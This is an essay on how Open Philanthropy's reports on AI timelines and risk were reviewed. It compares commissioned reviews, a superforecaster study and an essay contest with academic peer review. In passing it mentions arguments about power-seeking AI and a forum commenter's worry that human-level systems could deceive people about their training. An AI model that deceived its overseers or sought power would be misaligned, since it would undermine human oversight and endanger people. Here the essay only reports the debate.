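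Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Cotra's draft, defended the attempt to test an apparently obvious belief against precise predictions, but he doubted the prediction that news of transformative AI would raise interest rates. Such news might instead push rates down by making investors want to save more, for instance because they expected to live longer or feared missing out on extreme wealth. This problem is more serious than the others because low rates would then be weak evidence of what investors believed, even if markets were efficient.

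Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay of his own, thought "refuted" was too strong, since investors with a lot of money at stake had good reason to be right. He also applied the idea to AI companies. With world output at about $100 trillion a year, a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth 0.1 × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion, or $10 trillion. Companies' valuations and spending in 2023 were far below this, so he concluded that even they thought AGI was distant. Such arguments depend on prices at the time and weaken or reverse if investment surges.

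### Uncertain inputs and dependent steps

Alex Bates won a third prize for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which challenged how reports such as Carlsmith's combine probabilities. Bates used the spread of answers from a survey for each step instead of a single number. The title alludes to work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no alien civilisations. The average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a high chance of none, because a few very crowded possible universes raise the average. In the same way, a few very dangerous possible futures can raise the average risk from AI.

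Much of the criticism concerned the averaging method. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which involves converting each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back into a probability. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean of the probabilities, 9.7%.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch defended the geometric mean, which he said had performed best at predicting complex events. He thought the real mistake was treating the answers at each step as independent. For example, half the forecasters might answer 10% at each of two steps and the other half 90%. If the steps are independent, an optimist's first answer is as likely to be paired with a pessimist's second answer as with another optimist's. If each person is instead consistently optimistic or pessimistic, the only possible products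 are 1% and 81%.

| | Independent steps | Consistent optimists and pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 25% | 41% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 17% |

Sevilla would have calculated each person's total and then averaged the totals. He seems right, because someone who expects misaligned systems to cause huge damage is also likely to expect them to win. Mixing different people's answers breaks that connection and makes the risk look smaller.

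Sanders pointed out that a single answer of 0% would reduce a geometric mean to zero. Sevilla thought anyone who gave such an answer was not taking the question seriously, and suggested ignoring it or replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones. One Good Judgment superforecaster did have an overall estimate of 0.0% in Carlsmith's spreadsheet.

### What the judges learned

Chris Leong asked on the forum how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, since the winning essays suggested that it should worry less. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view and that, even for the judges, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their views, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of the risk than they were.

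This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the rules, which gave two thirds of the weight to changing a judge's beliefs. Individual judges may have changed their minds on particular points without the group's overall views changing much. Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, asked Schukraft whether any entry had shifted a probability or clarified a concept for any of the judges, but the thread has no answer.

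The announcement warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and liked some for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected. Mowshowitz thought this made the results hard to use, because readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found valuable. He expected most of the effort to go to waste. He then set up prediction markets on whether he would find each winning essay worth the time to review. Based on those markets, he wrote a response to Quintin Pope's essay, which had won the other first prize.

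Pope had argued against expecting a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities jump suddenly and its alignment does not keep up. People who expect one often point to how quickly humans outstripped other animals. Pope attributed that jump to features of human evolution that AI training does not share. A commenter, Max H, objected that the real worry was human-level systems, which could reflect on their own training and deceive people, however gradually they reached that level. Pope replied that the essay had also considered sudden gains at that level. This was the thread's only exchange about a winning essay that included the essay's author.

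Stein-Perlman worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choice of winners. Of the essays he had looked at, he thought Bates's was methodologically doomed and two others were weak evidence at best. He named Cotra's and Davidson's reports as better work. Sanders was disappointed that five of the six winners had written about risk and only one about timelines. The rules had not promised an equal split, but he would have liked to know in advance if the judges cared more about risk.

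Some of the entries that dealt most directly with the reports won nothing. In one, Marius Hobbhahn reworked Cotra's model. In another, Matt Beard compared Davidson's reasoning to Descartes meditating alone and argued that knowledge of future AI has to come from observation. A forum reader who listed both as highlights noted that Hobbhahn's entry had one comment and Beard's had six.

### Who each method reached

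Good Judgment recruited people for their forecasting record and asked them to review the report whatever they thought of the subject. This avoided a problem with the earlier reviews, which people who considered AI risk silly could decline to write. The forecasters were not a random sample, and Mathers thought some might belong to the effective altruism movement. But they had less reason than AI safety researchers to find the argument convincing, and their names did not appear on their reviews.

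Entrants to the contest were self-selected. Open Philanthropy encouraged them to post their essays on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum and accepted work already public there. The contest probably reached mostly people who followed the debate closely enough to have something to submit, including some, like Barnett's fellow critic Hobbhahn, who were already publishing objections without pay. But it let entrants choose their own arguments, including one from interest rates that a survey about six premises would probably not have produced.

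The two efforts cost similar amounts in total but differed in how much an individual critic could expect to earn. The Good Judgment contract came to $11,000 for each of the 21 reviewers, although it also covered the company's work and the additional forecasts. In the contest, only six of 135 entries won anything, and the judges were people whose views the entrants were trying to overturn. An economist or computer scientist who thought the reports were nonsense would have had little financial reason to spend a month writing a critique.

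## How this review compares with academic peer review

| Case | Who chose the reviewers? | Paid? | When did they review? | Could they stop or change it? | Comments public? | Did the author reply? | Can readers recompute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | Carlsmith | Not stated | Before release | No | Notes on many interviews, but no comments on drafts | Only within the report | By hand |
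| Biological anchors | Open Philanthropy, then any forum reader | Some, probably | Before and after release | No, and the draft stayed a draft | Yes, some of them late | To some critics | Yes, with a spreadsheet and code |
| Priors for AI timelines | Open Philanthropy | Probably | Before release | No, but small edits followed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an online tool |
| Explosive growth | Open Philanthropy | Probably | Some on drafts, some on the final version | No, but Davidson rewrote parts | Eight reviews, with others unpublished | Yes | In part |
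| Power-seeking AI | Open Philanthropy | Probably | After the draft was public | No, and the argument stayed the same | 12 of 13 | Yes, to many | Yes, by multiplying six numbers |
| Superforecasters | Good Judgment | Yes | After release | No | 17 of 21 | Briefly | Yes |
| Essay contest | Entrants chose themselves | Six of 135 | After release | No | If entrants posted them | Rarely | Depends on the essay |

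Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could refuse publication in any of these cases, and the organisation picked most of the reviewers. The "probably" entries in the table are based on a remark by Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, that foundations such as Open Philanthropy paid generously for reviews.

Most of the criticism is public, which would be unusual at a journal. Karnofsky explained that when experts reviewed the brain report, Open Philanthropy had not yet designed its process to end in published reviews. He listed two documents that nobody had formally reviewed, Roodman's growth model and a history of past AI forecasts.

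Reviews seem to have had more effect when they came earlier. Halpern read the priors report before release and Korinek read an early version of the growth report, and readers can trace edits in both reports to their comments. Carlsmith's reviewers commented on a report that was already public, and he did not change its argument.

A LessWrong reader was surprised that so few mainstream machine-learning researchers had reviewed the power-seeking report. Carlsmith replied that Open Philanthropy had approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree, in either direction. It also wanted to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and it gave staff at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute an open invitation to review. It did not prioritize the reaction of machine-learning researchers in particular. A good journal editor also looks for critics, but here Carlsmith's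 employer found them and decided which fields' reactions to prioritize.

### The case that it was good enough

Karnofsky doubted that forecasts of transformative AI belong in any academic field. He compared them to the election model at the website FiveThirtyEight, which predicted who would win, whereas political scientists study how governments and voters interact. GiveWell's search for the best charity differs from development economics in a similar way. If he is right, a journal might have rejected Cotra's report because she asked the wrong kind of question, however well she answered it.

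The reports were also too long and too broad for most journals. Cotra's draft ran to 169 pages and Davidson's growth report to 95. A neuroscientist could not have refereed Cotra's forecast of computing prices, so an editor would have needed a specialist for each part. Open Philanthropy arranged roughly that. If the reports had been split into papers of ordinary length, it's not clear who would have refereed the final estimates, which depend on how the parts combine.

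Journals are also slow. Reinstein, in *Bridging the gap between EA and academia*, says publication in economics takes between six months and ten years. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 within two years of sharing her draft, so a slow journal would have published a forecast she no longer believed. Karnofsky compared waiting for an expert consensus on AI to waiting during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the evidence was already available but the situation didn't fit the patterns institutions were used to. This is a good argument for acting on uncertain forecasts but a weaker one against independent referees, because economists routinely release a working paper and send it to a journal at the same time, and Open Philanthropy could have done the same.

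The published exchanges are the best part of the defence. The forum user who quoted critical passages from the reviews of Davidson's two reports also asked why those reviews had led to so little change, and Davidson pointed to his written reply to each one. He thought the exchanges had replaced a worry about missing some big consideration with the knowledge that certain experts disagreed for specific reasons, and that he and his colleagues could "hold our own in a disagreement". Davidson is not the best judge of whether they did, but readers can check because the reviews and his replies are both published.

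Outsiders could also check how Karnofsky had used the reports. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco fitted probability curves to Cotra's forecast, Davidson's priors and a survey of AI researchers, and compared the results with Karnofsky's numbers. The curves gave between 8% and 25% for 2036, consistent with his "more than 10%", and between 11% and 42% for 2060, below his 50%. Simon and Vasco still found his 2060 figure reasonable, partly because they had fitted the curves to other years and partly because Cotra and the surveyed researchers had given about 50% for 2060. They asked him to explain how he had weighted his sources.

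Karnofsky added his note about the unreviewed history of AI forecasts because an earlier version of Simon and Vasco's critique had asked for it. A commenter corrected Simon and Vasco, who had swapped two of Cotra's medians. They judged the reports' reviewers credible from their job titles, and told readers that they had not analysed the reviews. The reviewers they listed for biological anchors included a doctoral student, an anonymous reviewer and Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

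### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad made the opposite case on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in a series about how effective altruists form their beliefs. *Epistemics part 1 introduction* contrasts scholarly referees with the reviewers that effective altruists commission. He wrote that these reviewers often lack doctorates, have published little, share the movement's outlook and have no power to change the research.

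He expanded on this in June 2023. Open Philanthropy tended to tell authors who their reviewers were, and he thought a reviewer who wanted to stay on good terms with a generous funder would soften the criticism and add extra praise. He thought publishing the reviews made this worse, because reviewers would expect most of their readers to be committed effective altruists.

Some of these complaints don't apply well to the forecasting reports. Jones and Vollrath are established growth economists. Thorstad signed his review of Carlsmith's report, and that review gave the lowest probability of all twelve. There is more evidence of extra praise, since Garfinkel and Soares both complimented the report while disagreeing with its estimate by a factor of more than ten. But both also stated their probabilities, so the compliments do little to hide the disagreement.

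His complaint that reviewers had no power is harder to answer. Hanson, for example, trusted Davidson's simple model more for the median date of AGI than for the small chance of an early date. If the true probability rises to a peak and then falls, a curve that falls from the first year is least accurate at the start. The report's headline figure, 8% by 2036, is a small early chance of this kind. Davidson did try some other distributions, but he also decided whether he had tried enough.

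Thorstad later recalled that some of the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned were unenthusiastic, and that it did not always act on them. He had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after negative reviews, though he said this might occasionally have happened. The fact that he had not heard of a case is weak evidence that there were none, because outsiders would probably not hear about an unpublished report.

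Critics can add that people treated drafts as finished work. *Biological Anchors* points out that Cotra's draft was officially "informal" but was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion of these topics was "too small, homogeneous and insular", but he didn't think this was a reason to wait before acting.

Thorstad's own experience partly supports the defenders. He sent his paper on power-seeking theorems to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, where an editor rejected it because the arguments it criticised seemed too poor to deserve a reply. The editor worried that publishing a rebuttal "could lend legitimacy" to them. Thorstad says this is the most common reason leading journals reject his criticisms of effective altruism. If journals won't publish even the criticism, researchers who want these arguments tested also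 have to look outside them.

Thorstad's June 2023 essay drew no comments when copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, but a similar proposal did in May 2026. A forum user suggested that effective altruist organisations pay outside experts to review their papers, and preferably their research plans too, through a commercial service that promised reports within ten days. A mathematician liked the general idea but doubted the deadline, since journals usually gave them 60 to 90 days for a review and the whole process took at least six months.

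The mathematician's last review took 10 to 15 hours, and a fair price would have been about $300 to $500. Three such reviews would cost at most $1,500, whereas the Good Judgment contract cost $11,000 per superforecaster. A 169-page report would take longer to review than a mathematics paper, but Open Philanthropy could have afforded to hire an independent editor and referees.

### How much referees catch

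Thorstad's argument depends on peer review working well. He cites a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. He also cites a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) of submissions to four top economics journals, which found that papers referees recommended more strongly later received more citations. This suggests that referees can recognise work their colleagues will use, but the study does not show how often they notice that a paper is wrong.

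Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports mentioned an average of two of the eight. The researchers randomly varied whether reviewers knew who wrote the paper and whether they had to sign their reports, and neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found. This is some evidence against Thorstad's view that reviewers need anonymity to do their job, although the *BMJ* reviewers were not criticising a funder.

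Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Training them made little difference to later results.

More reviewers should find more errors. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each error (2.58 out of 9), two together would find about half of the errors, three would find 64%, and eight, the number of published reviews of Davidson's growth report, would find 93%. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, so the true figures are lower, but Open Philanthropy's long lists of reviewers should still catch more errors than a journal's two or three.

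The planted errors were flaws in the design and reporting of medical studies, where the experimenters knew the right answer. Nobody can plant an error in a forecast of 40% in the same way, because nobody knows the right probability. Open Philanthropy's review also missed ordinary mistakes. For example, neither four academics nor a separate check of the calculations caught the mistake in the priors report where Davidson divided 11 by 4.

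The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have tested whether its final decisions are reliable. In 2014 they gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. If each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, roughly the conference's acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 58. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found disagreement on 23%. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

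Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked at how often the papers had been cited. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers that were published elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

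Chance could also have misled an editor who handled Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy's readers could see the answers of all twelve reviewers, seven of whom gave a lower overall probability than his 5% and five a higher one. If the editor had instead picked three of those reviewers at random, there is about a 20% chance that all three would have been on the same side of his estimate. The editor might then have thought that experts broadly agreed about whether it was too high or too low.

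More recent evidence suggests that many errors still get through peer review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi et al., 2025) used a language model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. The model flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper from NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 from NeurIPS 2025. Human experts checked 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263. The increase from 2021 to 2025 may mean that referees are overworked, or that papers have become longer or more complicated.

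Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, discuss many possible reforms and agree that assessing peer review fairly would require more comprehensive and rigorous data. The experiments so far show that a journal's approval is a weaker guarantee than Thorstad implies. They can't show that Open Philanthropy's method was any better, because nobody has run a similar test on it.

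### From a report to a book chapter

Oxford University Press eventually published Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI as "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", one of 30 chapters in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The book came out about four years after Carlsmith made his report public. He had posted a shorter version, written for the collection, in March 2023.

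The publication announcement calls the book the first peer-reviewed edited volume on longtermism. Editors of such collections usually invite contributions on a theme and then have them refereed, so a chapter does not compete for space as a journal submission does. There seems to be no public record of who refereed Carlsmith's chapter or what they asked him to change. The clearest differences from the report are that the chapter is much shorter and its title is no longer a question, but readers can't tell which cuts Carlsmith made for length and which, if any, in response to a referee.

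Thorstad, one of the three editors, had put the risk Carlsmith describes at about 1 in 5 million. Academic editors often publish arguments they reject, and his involvement is a good sign that the book was open to disagreement. But Open Philanthropy's table of reviews lists his probability beside Carlsmith's and the chapter doesn't, so in this respect the academic version gives readers less information than the original review did.

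Carlsmith's academic publication still involved people with close ties to those who had already reviewed his work. Hilary Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad and Tarsney had both worked. Tarsney and Greaves also co-wrote a chapter for the book. Few philosophers work on longtermism, so any editor would have had trouble finding qualified referees with no connection to that group.

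### A later paper on explosive growth

Davidson's argument about economic growth also led to a more academic paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which covers three arguments that AI could raise growth by about a factor of ten and nine arguments that it could not. Erdil and Besiroglu released it as a preprint, which doesn't need a referee's approval. Open Philanthropy supported the project, and they thank Davidson, Shulman, Korinek, Sevilla and Barnett, among others, for feedback. All five had written, reviewed or criticised the earlier reports.

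Their first argument is about whether doubling everything that people can build would more than double output, a question that Korinek had urged Davidson to focus on. Let β measure how strongly output responds to more capital, which here includes AI workers, and let r measure how strongly technology responds to more research. Growth keeps speeding up if β + r is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu used 0.32 as their estimate of r for the American economy, so β only has to be above 0.68. Many economists would put β at 1, reasoning that a second copy of every factory and worker should produce a second copy of the output.

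The second argument does not depend on any improvement in technology. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that can replace one worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000. They estimated this cost from Carlsmith's brain report. His figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, and a dollar's worth of hardware could do about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, so replacing one worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, the economy would have to save at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past.

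This result is very sensitive to the brain estimate. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. At 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's main range, no saving rate would be high enough. Cheaper hardware would lower the required saving rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu called it conservative to assume constant prices. Even so, a referee might well have asked for the calculation to cover Carlsmith's whole range.

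Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even". They thought many objections lacked numbers. For example, critics say land or energy will limit growth but don't show how much growth those limits would still allow. Erdil and Besiroglu took other objections more seriously, including regulation and possible bottlenecks, and warned against high confidence in their estimate.

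The paper also seems to misreport Davidson's estimate. It describes him as giving explosive growth a 30% probability if sufficiently advanced AI is developed, but his best guesses imply about 27% without that condition and 60% with it. Davidson gave feedback on the paper, so even comments from a cited author don't guarantee that a paper will describe his work correctly.

### Evaluation without a journal

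The Unjournal evaluates research but, unlike a journal, does not decide whether to publish it. It commissions expert evaluations of work that is usually already public, and publishes them with ratings, a manager's summary and any response from the authors. Reinstein, its founder, describes its initial focus as quantitative research that can inform global priorities, especially in economics and policy. The Unjournal's own managers choose the evaluators, so the author's employer does not have to.

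The Unjournal evaluated "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth," a paper by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones that Davidson had studied closely. The paper had already appeared in 2019 as a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book. Two economists wrote signed reviews. Seth Benzell scored the paper 80 out of 100, and Phil Trammell gave it 92.

Trammell thought it was the best economics paper yet on its subject, but that it had more mistakes than usual. He had found an error in a proof about the conditions under which output becomes infinite in a finite time, and the authors now keep a corrected proof on their websites. He also thought they had failed to highlight their most striking result. One of their examples implies that fully automating both production and research always makes output infinite in a finite time, but they never quite state this.

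Benzell objected to the assumption that people save a constant share of income. In his models, young workers save for retirement and older people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so saving falls, and later generations can end up poorer despite better technology. This is also a problem for Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, which depends on a saving rate of at least 20%. They acknowledged that AI could raise or lower saving.

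Open Philanthropy could have asked a body like The Unjournal to evaluate its reports without delaying publication. The Unjournal had its evaluators score the paper on fixed criteria and give ranges for at least some scores. Doing the same for Open Philanthropy's reports would have made their reviews easier to compare. But authors can still ignore the evaluations, and The Unjournal's evaluators come partly from the same small group as Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Trammell, for example, had already reviewed drafts of both of Davidson's 2021 reports. Davidson's work on growth would also suit The Unjournal's focus on quantitative social science much better than Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking.
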